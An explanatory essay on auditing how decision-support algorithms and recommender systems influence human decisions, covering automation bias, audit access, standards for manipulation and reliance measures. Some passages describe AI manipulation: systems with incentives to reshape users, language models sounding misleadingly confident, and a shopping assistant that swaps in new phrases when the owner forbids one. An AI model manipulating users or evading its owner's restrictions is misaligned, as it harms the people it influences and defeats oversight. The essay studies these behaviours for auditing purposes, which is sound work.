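# Auditing and controlling the influence of algorithms on human decisions

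## Decision-support algorithms, audits and controls

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, ranking or recommendation and leaves the final decision to that person. Judges, police forces, welfare offices, lenders and employers all use such systems. Busuioc (2020) writes in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that this arrangement is more common than full automation in the public sector.

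Bail hearings are a common setting for decision-support algorithms. The judge has a file with the charge, the defendant's record, the lawyers' arguments and a score from a program that estimates how likely the defendant is to offend again. The judge reads the score, then follows it or decides against it. US courts have used one such commercial program, COMPAS, for both bail and sentencing.

A decision-support system's influence is the difference between what a person decides with the system and what the same person would have decided without it, or with another version of it. For example, a risk score influences a judge who would have released a defendant based on the file alone but orders detention after seeing "high risk". Agreement with the score is poor evidence of influence, since a judge who already meant to order detention would also agree with a high score. Influence can be beneficial,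 as when a score corrects a judge's mistake, and people disagree about when it becomes undue.

A score can distort a person's judgement through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring advice, takes its formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who describe automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by acting on a wrong output, as when a judge detains someone on a score that the file contradicts, and an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

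Anchoring occurs when the first figure or verdict a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. This can happen even if they reject the figure. For example, a judge who would have put a defendant's risk at 4 out of 10 sees an 8, thinks it far too high, and settles on 6. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* applies the idea to software that estimates how much of an essay a machine wrote. Its experiment compares a displayed figure of 7% with one of 87%, on the reasoning that the number may fix the teacher's view before any close reading.

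A score is only one of the routes by which a system can move a decision:

- Open recommendation: the program names a decision, such as "detain" or "reject".
- Order of presentation: the program puts some options at the top, where people look first.
- Selection and omission: the program passes ten applications to a manager and holds back the other two hundred.
- Framing: the program shows the same figure in red, or beside a warning sign.
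- Repetition: the program shows a person the same kind of content until it becomes familiar.
- Conversation: a chatbot argues for an answer in fluent prose and replies to objections.
- Habits learned over time: a person leans on the program for years and loses practice at judging without it.

The evidence behind these routes is uneven. On conversation, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it a plausible concern that fluent text makes this bias worse than older tools did, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly. On habits, Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation.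 They believed that they had kept a high degree of skill, but they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. The tests show that the pilots overestimated their skill, but one round can't show that automation caused the shortfall.

### Who audits, and what they can see

An algorithm audit is a structured check of an algorithmic system against a stated standard. However, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy complain in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) that researchers call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. Without a stated standard, an auditor can offer only advice, according to *Auditing algorithms* (2022) by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a body of four UK regulators.

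Whether COMPAS is judged fair depends on the standard used. Journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with defendants' behavior over the following two years and reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer defended it using a different standard, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same reoffending rate in every group. Both arguments had merit, but computer scientists later showed that a risk score cannot in general meet both standards at once when the groups reoffend at different rates.

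Four kinds of auditor do this work, and they differ a good deal in what they can see. The table follows the scheme in Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, with examples from the UK regulators' paper.

| Who audits | Usual access | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Full | Google's engineers review one another's code |
| A hired auditor | Partial, under controlled conditions | Google offered the UK competition authority a trustee to check its internal processes |
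| A regulator | Partial or full, through legal powers | Australia's competition regulator inspected Trivago's hotel rankings |
| An outsider | Inputs and outputs only | ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later offences |

Outsiders include academics, journalists, campaign groups and ordinary users who notice something odd and test it together. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) counts this user testing as a new kind of third-party audit. In the Trivago case, access to the algorithm allowed the regulator to find that the site weighted its ranking towards hotels that paid it higher commissions rather than towards the cheapest rates.

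Auditors can have three broad levels of access to a system. With documents alone, an auditor can check whether an organisation has sensible policies and has followed them. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the system and record the outputs, but cannot inspect its code, data or internal workings. This can show that outputs are skewed, but usually not why. With full access, often called white-box access, the auditor can look for the reason in the code and training data. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes seven levels of access. At the lowest, the auditor has little more than a checklist. Intermediate levels add information such as the real outcomes, which the auditor can compare with the predictions, or the objective that the developers trained the model to optimise.

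Companies resist giving auditors deeper access to their models because it exposes trade secrets and personal data, and researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each network's size, its number of queries and how deeply it could access a model's internals. For estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, extra queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access. For catching a developer who had passed off the response to one input as the response to another, access to the model's internals was decisive. For detecting lies by large language models, access to one hidden layer made a crucial difference, but access to further layers did not. Black-box access may therefore be enough for some questions,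 given plenty of data, but inadequate for others.

Where an audit falls on the scale from black box to white box doesn't indicate how well it measures an algorithm's influence on people. An auditor with all of COMPAS's code would still need court records or an experiment to learn what judges do with its scores.

### Controls

A control is a standing measure that limits a system's influence, such as a design rule, a review step, a warning, monitoring or the power to switch the system off. Controls can limit the problems that auditors find. Suppose an auditor finds that judges follow high scores even when the file shows that the program has confused two defendants. The court could then require judges to record a provisional decision before they see the score. A second audit would check whether the rule had changed anything.

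Audits and controls each do little without the other. The UK regulators heard from people in the field that organisations sometimes take too little action after an audit, partly because those affected have no means of redress. An audit also describes a system at one moment, while developers may retrain a model weekly or even daily, so controls have to work between audits. Without an audit, a control may exist only on paper. Vecchione and colleagues recount a test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored its advice to use a 99% confidence threshold for public safety work. The testers had used the product's default setting of 80%, so the software as shipped did not apply the safeguard in Amazon's manual.

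The most common control is human oversight, in which a person monitors the system's outputs and can reject them. Some laws require a human reviewer as a check on the algorithm, but Busuioc points out that human reviewers are prone to automation bias. Auditors should therefore test whether the reviewer catches errors.

### Where the methods come from

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s, as manufacturers were handing more of the pilot's work to computers, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios designed to allow errors of omission and commission. In a later experiment, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates do a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended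 actions. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail but the gauges never did.

The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, and students without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and only one student followed none.

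Blind trust does not explain this very well, because the students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. They guessed that it caught about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against about 84 for those without it. An auditor who looked only at the total would have approved the aid and missed the new errors that came with it. The students worked at a desktop computer with nothing at stake, so we can infer little from these rates about cockpits or courtrooms.

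Vecchione and colleagues trace the word "audit" to a different tradition, which began in the 1940s and 1950s when American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. In the 1970s the US housing department sponsored large tests in which real people went looking for a home, and the results influenced federal policy. Researchers later used written applications instead of testers. In a well-known study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed in the applicant's apparent race, and employers called back the apparently Black applicants much less often. The method is to hold everything constant except one attribute, so that any difference in treatment must come from that attribute. Researchers can test an algorithm's influence on decisions in the same way, by holding the case constant and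 varying the score.

Researchers began applying the method to software around 2013, according to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023). The first targets were online platforms, which outsiders could test without permission. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) lists early results on prices in online shops, gender discrimination on job sites and political slant in search. Some researchers wrote programs, known as sock puppets, that posed as users. In 2015, researchers using one such tool, AdFisher, found that Google showed more advertisements for high-paying jobs to accounts registered as male. Other researchers recruited volunteers who shared what the platform had shown them. Results from both methods can be hard to reproduce and go out of date quickly, as *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, acknowledges.

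### What most audits leave out

Algorithm audits inherited a limitation of the job-applicant studies, most of which stopped at the invitation to interview. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 such studies, only 13 of which went as far as the job offer. The analysis showed that substantial further discrimination happens after the invitation. An audit of a risk score usually stops at a similar point, measuring the score but not the decision the judge then makes.

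The categories that auditors use describe what a system does. Koshiyama and colleagues sort the risks into explainability, robustness, fairness and privacy. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of published audits, sorts the problems into discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. An auditor could work through all eight without recording any user's decision. In the ProPublica dispute, both sides likewise argued about the accuracy of the scores across groups, and neither argument required knowing how often judges followed the scores.

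Busuioc wrote in 2020 that accountability for decision-support algorithms means examining both the output and its effect on the human decision-maker, and that "we know surprisingly little" about that effect. In 2026, Vadlamani and colleagues included audits of human-AI interaction among the types of audit that deployed systems need, but added that there are no good benchmarks for them and that it is unclear where to start.

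Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sociotechnical Audits* that most algorithm audits do not audit users. They built a browser tool to do this and tested it on advertising. For a week, the tool recorded the advertisements that 244 paid volunteers saw. The researchers then paired the volunteers at random and swapped all the advertisements within each pair for another week. People responded better on every measure to advertisements aimed at them than to their partner's. But after a week of seeing their partner's advertisements, they responded better to those than they had before. This change, which the researchers could not have found by examining the targeting software alone, suggests that some of the apparent power of targeting comes from repetition.

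Clicking on an advertisement matters far less than ordering someone's detention, and the method depended on volunteers who let researchers alter what they saw. Lam and colleagues concede that it cannot be used in some settings. The journalists who examined risk scores in bail and sentencing could not have asked judges to rule on real defendants under different algorithms.

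## When influence is undue or unintended

Good advice also changes decisions, so an auditor who finds that a system has changed people's decisions still needs a standard for deciding whether to object. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in terms of manipulation, which they contrast with coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable choice, and with rational persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their resulting beliefs.

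Two cases help test the main proposed standards for undue influence. In the first, hospital software warns a doctor that a new drug will interact badly with one the patient already takes. The warning is correct, and the doctor cancels the prescription without thinking about it. In the second, a shopping assistant recommends a kettle and praises it truthfully, but the kettle's maker has paid for the recommendation. The shopper doesn't know this, thinks over the recommendation and buys the kettle. Most people would probably find the paid recommendation more troubling than the warning, although the shopper thought more than the doctor did.

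### Reasoning and concealment

Undue influence is often thought to bypass a person's reasoning. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) explains why this idea is hard to turn into a definition. Read strictly, it covers only things like hypnosis and subliminal messages, as people imagine them to work, and leaves out guilt trips. Read loosely, it covers any influence other than rational argument, including dressing up for a job interview and showing people graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking.

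Under this idea, an auditor would also misjudge both cases. The auditor would flag a correct warning that protected a patient, because the doctor did no reasoning, and would pass the assistant, because the shopper weighed true statements about a kettle.

Some philosophers have corrected the idea by asking what the influence responds to. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The alert tracks reasons, since it appears only when two drugs interact, but the assistant would have praised the kettle whether or not it suited the shopper. An auditor could check this by changing the facts. If the assistant still recommends the kettle when its quality drops but stops when the payment stops, the recommendation depends on the payment.

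In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) emphasize concealment, defining manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. In their example, a doctor's contact details on a health website inform people who are looking for a doctor. But showing a psychiatrist's advertisement to people the advertiser suspects are depressed, at the hours when they are likely to feel worst, would be manipulative even if the advertisement were entirely true.

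This handles both cases better. The alert is visible, though the doctor may not notice the habit of following it. The payment to promote the kettle is hidden, and a clear "sponsored" label would remove much of the objection.

However, people also object to influence they can see. Nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, and most people would call them manipulative. Uber has shown drivers who tried to leave its app a plainly visible reminder of their progress towards an earnings goal. Susser and colleagues accept that many drivers may understand what the app is doing. They suspect that when guilt-tripping or temptation is open, the manipulator has usually tried to hide it and failed. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but guilt trips as an exception.

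*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it or even that it is running, and that it is unclear which of these has to be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. Asking people whether a system influenced them doesn't settle this, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a taxonomy of manipulation by chatbots, suggests looking more narrowly for a gap between a stated purpose, such as helping, and a hidden one, such as upselling.

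### Harm, hidden interests and reflection

Judging influence only by whether it left anyone worse off, regardless of the method, seems too lenient. By this standard the alert is fine, and so is the shopping assistant, provided that the kettle is good and fairly priced. A distinction between two kinds of harm helps to explain the problem.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish outcome harm, which comes from what a person ends up believing or doing, from process harm, which comes from how the system influenced them. A system does process harm when it exploits a bias or misrepresents the facts and so damages the person's ability to decide. In their scheme, manipulation always does process harm and may also do outcome harm, while rational persuasion does no process harm but can still do outcome harm.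 For example, a system might give someone sound reasons to eat a healthier diet, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder.

Outcome harm varies widely from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore focus on process harm, partly because more people agree that it is wrong, and partly because outcomes have many other causes. They admit that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same conversation. The EU's AI Act also covers outcomes, and prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

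Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it steers them towards goals they chose themselves, because they no longer understand why they act as they do. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, objects that a person can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would need tests to show any loss of autonomy. Auditors should take this objection seriously, because finding a manipulative tactic in a product doesn't show that it weakened anybody's judgement.

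People object to the kettle mainly because of the payment, which suggests a standard based on whose interest the influence serves and whether the person influenced knows this. This standard gives the expected answer in both cases. It also explains why the alert would become suspect if a drug company had paid the software supplier to include it, even if the warning were correct. But the standard doesn't cover influence that benefits no outsider. There may be no hidden interest behind a program that frightens people into exercising for their own good, or behind a risk score that a judge follows out of habit.

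Another possible standard is whether the person would reject the influence on reflection. This standard draws on a common account of autonomy, in which people act autonomously if they could examine their reasons and endorse them as their own. The doctor would probably endorse following a correct alert. Shoppers might disagree about the kettle, since some would resent the payment and others would be happy with what they bought.

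An auditor can collect evidence on whether influence is undue. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. The later answers are weaker evidence, because a system that has changed what people want may also have changed what they approve of.

None of these standards is enough alone. Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, and others doubt that any definition can cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Anne Barnhill's practical suggestion to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether it is a problem. For an audit, a workable standard combines two such features. Influence is undue if it bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, or if it serves an interest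 hidden from that person.

The shopping assistant fails because of the hidden interest. The alert is harder to judge. A doctor who cancels a prescription because of a correct alert has made no mistake, and nobody can deliberate over everything. But if the doctor would have cancelled it just as quickly because of a false alert, the software has weakened the doctor's judgement. An auditor can't detect this from the correct alert, and so has to see what the doctor does when the alert is wrong.

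### Incentives and intent

Many definitions of manipulation assume that somebody intends to manipulate, which makes them hard to apply when the influence comes from software. Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness and harm raise the problems already described, but incentives and intent need explanation.

A system has an incentive to change people if that would increase its reward in training. Researchers can represent this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from the system's action to the things it affects and on to its reward. If a path from action to reward runs through some state of the user, the system has an incentive to control that state.

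When a program chooses posts for a social media feed, today's post affects the user's mood and tastes, which affect whether the user clicks tomorrow. If developers train the program to maximise total clicks over many days, it has an incentive to turn the user into someone who clicks more. Training it only on the immediate click does not create this incentive, although repeated retraining and tuning may still push the program in the same direction.

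An auditor can check whether a system has an incentive to influence users by examining how developers trained it, without observing any users. But an incentive doesn't prove that the system influenced anyone, because it may have had too little data or training to learn how.

Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives and exclude accidents, such as a harmful message that a program tries once while exploring at random. They do not claim that software has a mind, and they still hold its designers responsible.

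One of the authors, Henry Ashton, has offered a more exact definition based on criminal law. A system intends a result if:

- it could have acted differently;
- it can observe when the result occurs;
- it foresees that its action will cause the result; and
- the result benefits it.

The condition about foresight is especially hard to check because the auditor needs to know what the system predicts, and a language model's predictions are hard to read from its internal workings. A partial substitute is to block one route of influence and see whether the system finds another. Suppose the owner forbids the shopping assistant to call sponsored kettles "popular", and it starts to describe them as "nearly sold out". If the assistant keeps replacing forbidden phrases with new ones, and sales don't fall each time, the pattern looks more like planning than chance.

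Other writers loosen the requirement of intention or shift it to the people responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several options, including that manipulation needs no intention, that it does and so software cannot manipulate, and that software manipulates only in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method reveals any reasons to the person being influenced. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly raises the possibility of replacing intent with foreseeable harm, as negligence law does.

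Foreseeability has the advantage that auditors can look for evidence of it in company records, which may show whether a company tested for an effect, found it and released the product anyway. An auditor can establish that a system changed people's decisions without determining the company's intent, though intent may still matter for blame or penalties.

### Influence that nobody intended

Influence is unintended when neither the maker nor the user of a system wanted the change in people's decisions. Sometimes software arrives at a manipulative tactic that nobody chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out notifications and page layouts and keeps whichever ones increase a target such as time on the platform. It could easily settle on features that people would call manipulative if a human designer had picked them. Carroll and colleagues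 mention a possible example in language models, which often sound authoritative when they are wrong, because the confident tone may have misled the people who rated answers during training.

An auditor who searches for manipulative tactics might find them, but would miss cases where the software's output is plain and honest and the influence comes from people's own habits. In Skitka's simulated flying task, for example, students with an automated aid missed events that it failed to announce. An auditor could not have found this effect by examining the aid's messages, because it came from the absence of a message.

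Counting a system's manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for observing how people respond to them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that the frequency of such tactics did not consistently predict how successfully a Google model changed people's beliefs and behaviour.

The remedy also differs. Forbidding manipulative tactics achieves nothing if the system doesn't use them. The owner would have to change what people see, when they see it or how they work with the system.

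### The objection that no presentation is neutral

Defenders of nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented) often point out that every presentation pushes people in some direction. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and has to put one figure first even when giving both. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. Likewise, some product has to come first in a list of search results. If influence is unavoidable, it may seem unreasonable to object to it.

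Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that an institution can slant a decision before it has any options to present. When it represents a family's need as a predicted cost, or an applicant's merit as a score, it has already shaped which options look realistic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, against defenders of nudges, that the unavoidability of some influence does not justify using it deliberately. In its example, passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man to push a rival candidate out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

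This is a good reply about blame, but an auditor also needs a way to measure influence. An auditor can do this by comparing versions, even if none is neutral. Suppose a hospital tells half its patients, chosen at random, the survival rate and tells the other half the death rate. The facts are identical, so any difference in the patients' choices beyond chance comes from the wording. If the difference is large, the hospital should worry about it whichever wording it prefers.

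The size of an algorithm's influence depends on what it is compared with. Carroll and colleagues ask whether having no recommender system would mean random posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. Each comparison could give a different answer for the same product, so auditors need to state which baseline they used. The comparison also cannot show which version is better, because that depends on what people value.

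The objection is therefore stronger against some proposals than others. Popa Tache and Sararu (2026), in *Law, neuroscience, and authenticity by design*, call for both "standards of neutral design" and assessments of a design's cognitive impact. It is hard to see how anyone could certify a design as neutral, but an impact assessment could compare one design with another.

### The person the decision is about

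The shopper who buys the kettle both uses the system and lives with the result. In many other settings, the user and the person affected are different people, as when a doctor reads a drug alert and the patient goes without the drug, or a judge reads a risk score and the defendant goes to jail.

Ji complains that researchers studying human oversight usually ask whether a judge or caseworker exercises sound judgement with the software, and pay less attention to whether the person affected has room to understand and question the decision. Ji's paper is a philosophical argument and does not measure how often people lack that room, but the distinction affects how an auditor should apply every standard above.

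An auditor may find no undue influence on a judge who knows how a risk score works, reasons carefully about it and would endorse using it on reflection. But the defendant may never have heard of the score, or may object to it and have no way to refuse. Carroll and colleagues count influence as persuasion when a person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, but the judge can't assent on the defendant's behalf. Even an applicant who ticks a box to accept automated scoring may have had no real choice if the alternative was to go without a loan or a job.

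Some researchers propose telling people what they would need to change to get a different result, such as earning more to get a loan. Ji objects that this advice usually comes after someone else has fixed the goal. It also doesn't help a person who disputes the score itself. An auditor should therefore examine separately how the system affected the user's judgement and whether the person the decision is about could find out about the system, challenge it or refuse it.

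### Influences to look for

An auditor can observe signs of many forms of influence without knowing what anyone intended. El-Sayed and colleagues list anchoring, defaults, decoys, framing and cherry-picking as ways to alter the setting in which a person chooses. The table adds influences from the cases above.

| Influence | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | People follow outputs that other information shows to be wrong, or miss problems that the system did not flag |
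| Anchoring | People's own estimates move towards the displayed figure, even when the auditor picked it at random |
| Default | More people end up with an option when the system selects it in advance |
| Decoy | Adding an option that hardly anyone picks shifts choices between the other options |
| Framing | Choices change when the wording changes but the facts do not |
| Cherry-picking | People decide differently once they see the relevant facts that the system left out |
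| Hidden interest | Recommendations change when a payment starts or stops, with no change in quality or price |
| Pressure | People give in after repeated prompts that contain no new information |
| Influence rejected on reflection | People disapprove of the change in their decisions once they learn how it came about |

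## How influence can be measured, and the steps of an audit

Influence, as defined earlier, is a causal effect. An auditor can express it as the decision made with the advice minus the decision made without it. Suppose a welfare officer uses software that recommends whether to investigate a claim for fraud. An investigation counts as 1 and no investigation as 0. If the officer investigates only because the software recommended it, the influence on that decision is 1. If the officer would have investigated but doesn't because of the software, the influence is −1. If the officer would have made the same decision without the software, the influence is 0, even if the decision matches the advice.

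Nobody can observe how an officer would make the same decision both with and without the advice, because the officer can't forget the advice after reading it. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, use a thought experiment to describe the missing comparison. A user sees the feed a platform has selected, while the same user in an otherwise identical parallel universe sees a plain feed. Apart from chance, any difference in the user's later decisions must come from the feed.

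An auditor can't observe the same decision both with and without the advice, but can estimate the advice's average influence by showing it on a random half of the files, as the hospital in the earlier example told a random half of its patients the survival rate.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical audit, welfare officers decide yes or no on 1,000 old files for which the auditor already knows the correct answers. A computer picks half of the files at random, and officers see the software's advice only on those. In each half, the advice is right on 400 files and wrong on 100.

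| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Officers match the advice when it is right (400 files) | 385 | 395 |
| Officers match the advice when it is wrong (100 files) | 40 | 70 |
| Total agreement | 425 (85%) | 465 (93%) |
| Correct decisions | 445 (89%) | 425 (85%) |

A decision is correct if the officer matches right advice or departs from wrong advice. There were 445 correct decisions (385 plus 60) with the advice hidden and 425 (395 plus 30) with it shown.

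Officers who couldn't see the advice still matched it on 85% of files, because they and the software used much the same evidence. Showing them the advice raised the figure to 93%. The influence is the difference, 8 percentage points, or 40 files out of 500. An auditor who knew only the 93% couldn't calculate the influence, because they wouldn't know how often officers matched the advice without seeing it.

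Of the 40 extra agreements, 10 were on files where the advice was right and 30 on files where it was wrong. The officers therefore made 20 fewer correct decisions, and their accuracy fell from 89% to 85%. The influence averaged 8 points, but it was 2.5 points when the advice was right and 30 points when it was wrong.

An ordinary review of this office would probably miss the damage, because it shows up only in a comparison with officers who worked without the advice. The assisted officers were right on 85% of files and the software alone on 80%, so human oversight seems to add 5 percentage points. The officers also overrode the advice 35 times and were right in 30 of those cases, which looks like healthy scepticism.

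The 8 points are a net figure. If some officers distrust the software and deliberately decide against it, their changes offset those of officers who follow it, and the total change is larger than 8 points. Agreement may also be the wrong outcome to track. Wrong advice can cause needless investigations on some files and missed fraud on others, so the total number of investigations can stay the same while different people are investigated. The auditor should therefore record the decisions as well as whether they matched the advice. Whether a gap could be due to chance depends on the number of files.

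### Helpful and harmful switching

Researchers who study advice traditionally say that people over-rely on it when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject right advice. These labels are based only on the final decision. An officer who was wrong before seeing the advice gets the same label as one who gave up a correct judgement, although the advice changed only the second officer's mind.

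Newer measures also use the person's judgement before seeing the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a framework by Schemmer and colleagues with two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance covers people who start out right and receive wrong advice. An alternative approach uses odds ratios and the term "beneficial over-reliance" for helpful switching, so auditors who report over-reliance have to say which meaning they intend.

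To apply these measures to the welfare office, suppose that the assisted officers recorded a first judgement on every file, that these judgements were exactly as good as the unassisted officers' decisions, and that nobody moved away from the advice. The officers would have started out wrong on 15 files where the advice was right, and switched on 10 of them, or 67%. They would have started out right on 60 files where the advice was wrong, and held firm on 30 of them, or 50%. Harmful switches would have outnumbered helpful ones by three to one, although neither percentage looks terrible, because there were four times as many chances to make a harmful switch.

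*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to judging people's reliance on AI by whether the advice turned out to be right. A doctor who follows a test that is right 95% of the time will sometimes make a wrong diagnosis, but may still have made the sensible choice. The paper also points out that this usual standard leads to contradictory conclusions. In some experiments, people assisted by an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow its advice too little. Yet when researchers count the errors, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much.

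Their framework defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own:

$$\gamma = \Pr[\text{final decision} = \text{advice} \mid \text{advice} \neq \text{first judgement}]$$

Files where a person's first judgement matches the advice don't count towards the reliance level, because nobody can tell which one the person followed. In the welfare office, the officers' first judgements differed from the advice on 75 files. They followed the advice on 40 of these, so their reliance level was 53%.

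Guo and colleagues then compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who, for each file, chooses between the first judgement and the advice. The table shows their quantities applied to the welfare office.

| Quantity | How to find it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always keep the first judgement or always follow the advice, whichever does better | 89% |
| Benchmark | Choose the right one of the two whenever they differ | 92% |
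| Benchmark at the officers' reliance level | Choose as well as possible while following the advice in 40 of the 75 disagreements | 87% |
| The officers' own result | Count their correct decisions | 85% |

The benchmark is 92% because the first judgement and the advice were both wrong on 40 files, where no choice between them could help. The other figure is 87% because the advice was right in only 15 of the 75 disagreements, so someone who follows it in 40 of them must be wrong in at least 25.

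The officers fell 7 points short of the benchmark. Five of these points are reliance loss, which comes from following the advice too often or, in other cases, too rarely. The other two are discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong files. "Discrimination" here means telling good advice from bad, not bias by race or sex. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is 3 points here, to compare different tasks. They measure performance as a payoff, so an auditor could count a needless fraud investigation as worse than a missed fraud.

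The distinction matters because the two losses need different remedies. The officers in the example mainly need to follow the software less. In a real experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The experimenters suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have addressed the main problem.

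The baseline can also help identify experiments that are badly suited to finding out whether people and software do better together. This was the case in another of the reanalysed experiments, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was consistently better at the task. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by taking the human judgements into account.

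The framework has limits that matter for audits. The 92% benchmark is an upper bound because it assumes that the file always shows which side is right. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases. The framework covers choices between two recommendations and doesn't yet fit estimates such as a risk from 0 to 100, where people often settle between the two. Discrimination loss also has two possible causes, since people may misjudge the software's accuracy or their own.

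### A statistical test for content filters

A social media platform can affect what people buy, eat and vote for. A welfare office records its decisions, but an auditor usually can't see these personal choices and perhaps shouldn't. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) describes a test that compares feeds and needs no data on users or their decisions.

Their original version compares the feeds that a platform would show to two hypothetical users who differ in one respect, such as a left-leaning and a right-leaning user who both see medical advice about COVID-19. Cen and colleagues later adapted it to compare a user's filtered feed with a baseline feed, such as posts from the accounts the user follows, in chronological order. This version has five steps:

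1. The auditor makes up a user profile and runs it through the platform's filter and through the baseline program. This produces two feeds of $m$ posts each.
2. The auditor shuffles the two feeds, so that the analysis doesn't depend on which is which.
3. The auditor assumes that each feed came from a statistical model with $r$ adjustable numbers, together called $\theta$, and estimates these numbers from the posts.
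4. The auditor calculates the distance between the two estimates, weighted by the Fisher information $I$, which measures how precisely a feed of that kind pins down $\theta$.
5. The platform fails if the distance is above a threshold:

$$(\hat\theta' - \hat\theta'')^{\top} I\, (\hat\theta' - \hat\theta'') > \frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_r(1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms that the auditor will accept, and $\chi^2_r(1-\alpha)$ is the matching cut-off, found in standard tables of the chi-squared distribution. The auditor repeats the test for other profiles, and the platform has to pass on all of them. Each extra profile adds a chance of a false alarm, so an auditor who tests 50 profiles and wants at most a 5% risk of wrongly failing the platform should set $\alpha$ at 0.1%.

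As an invented example with a single adjustable number, suppose the auditor scores each post from −10 (hostile to vaccination) to +10 (favourable) and compares the average scores of two feeds of 100 posts each. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and $\alpha$ is 5%, the platform fails the audit when the averages differ by more than about 0.55.

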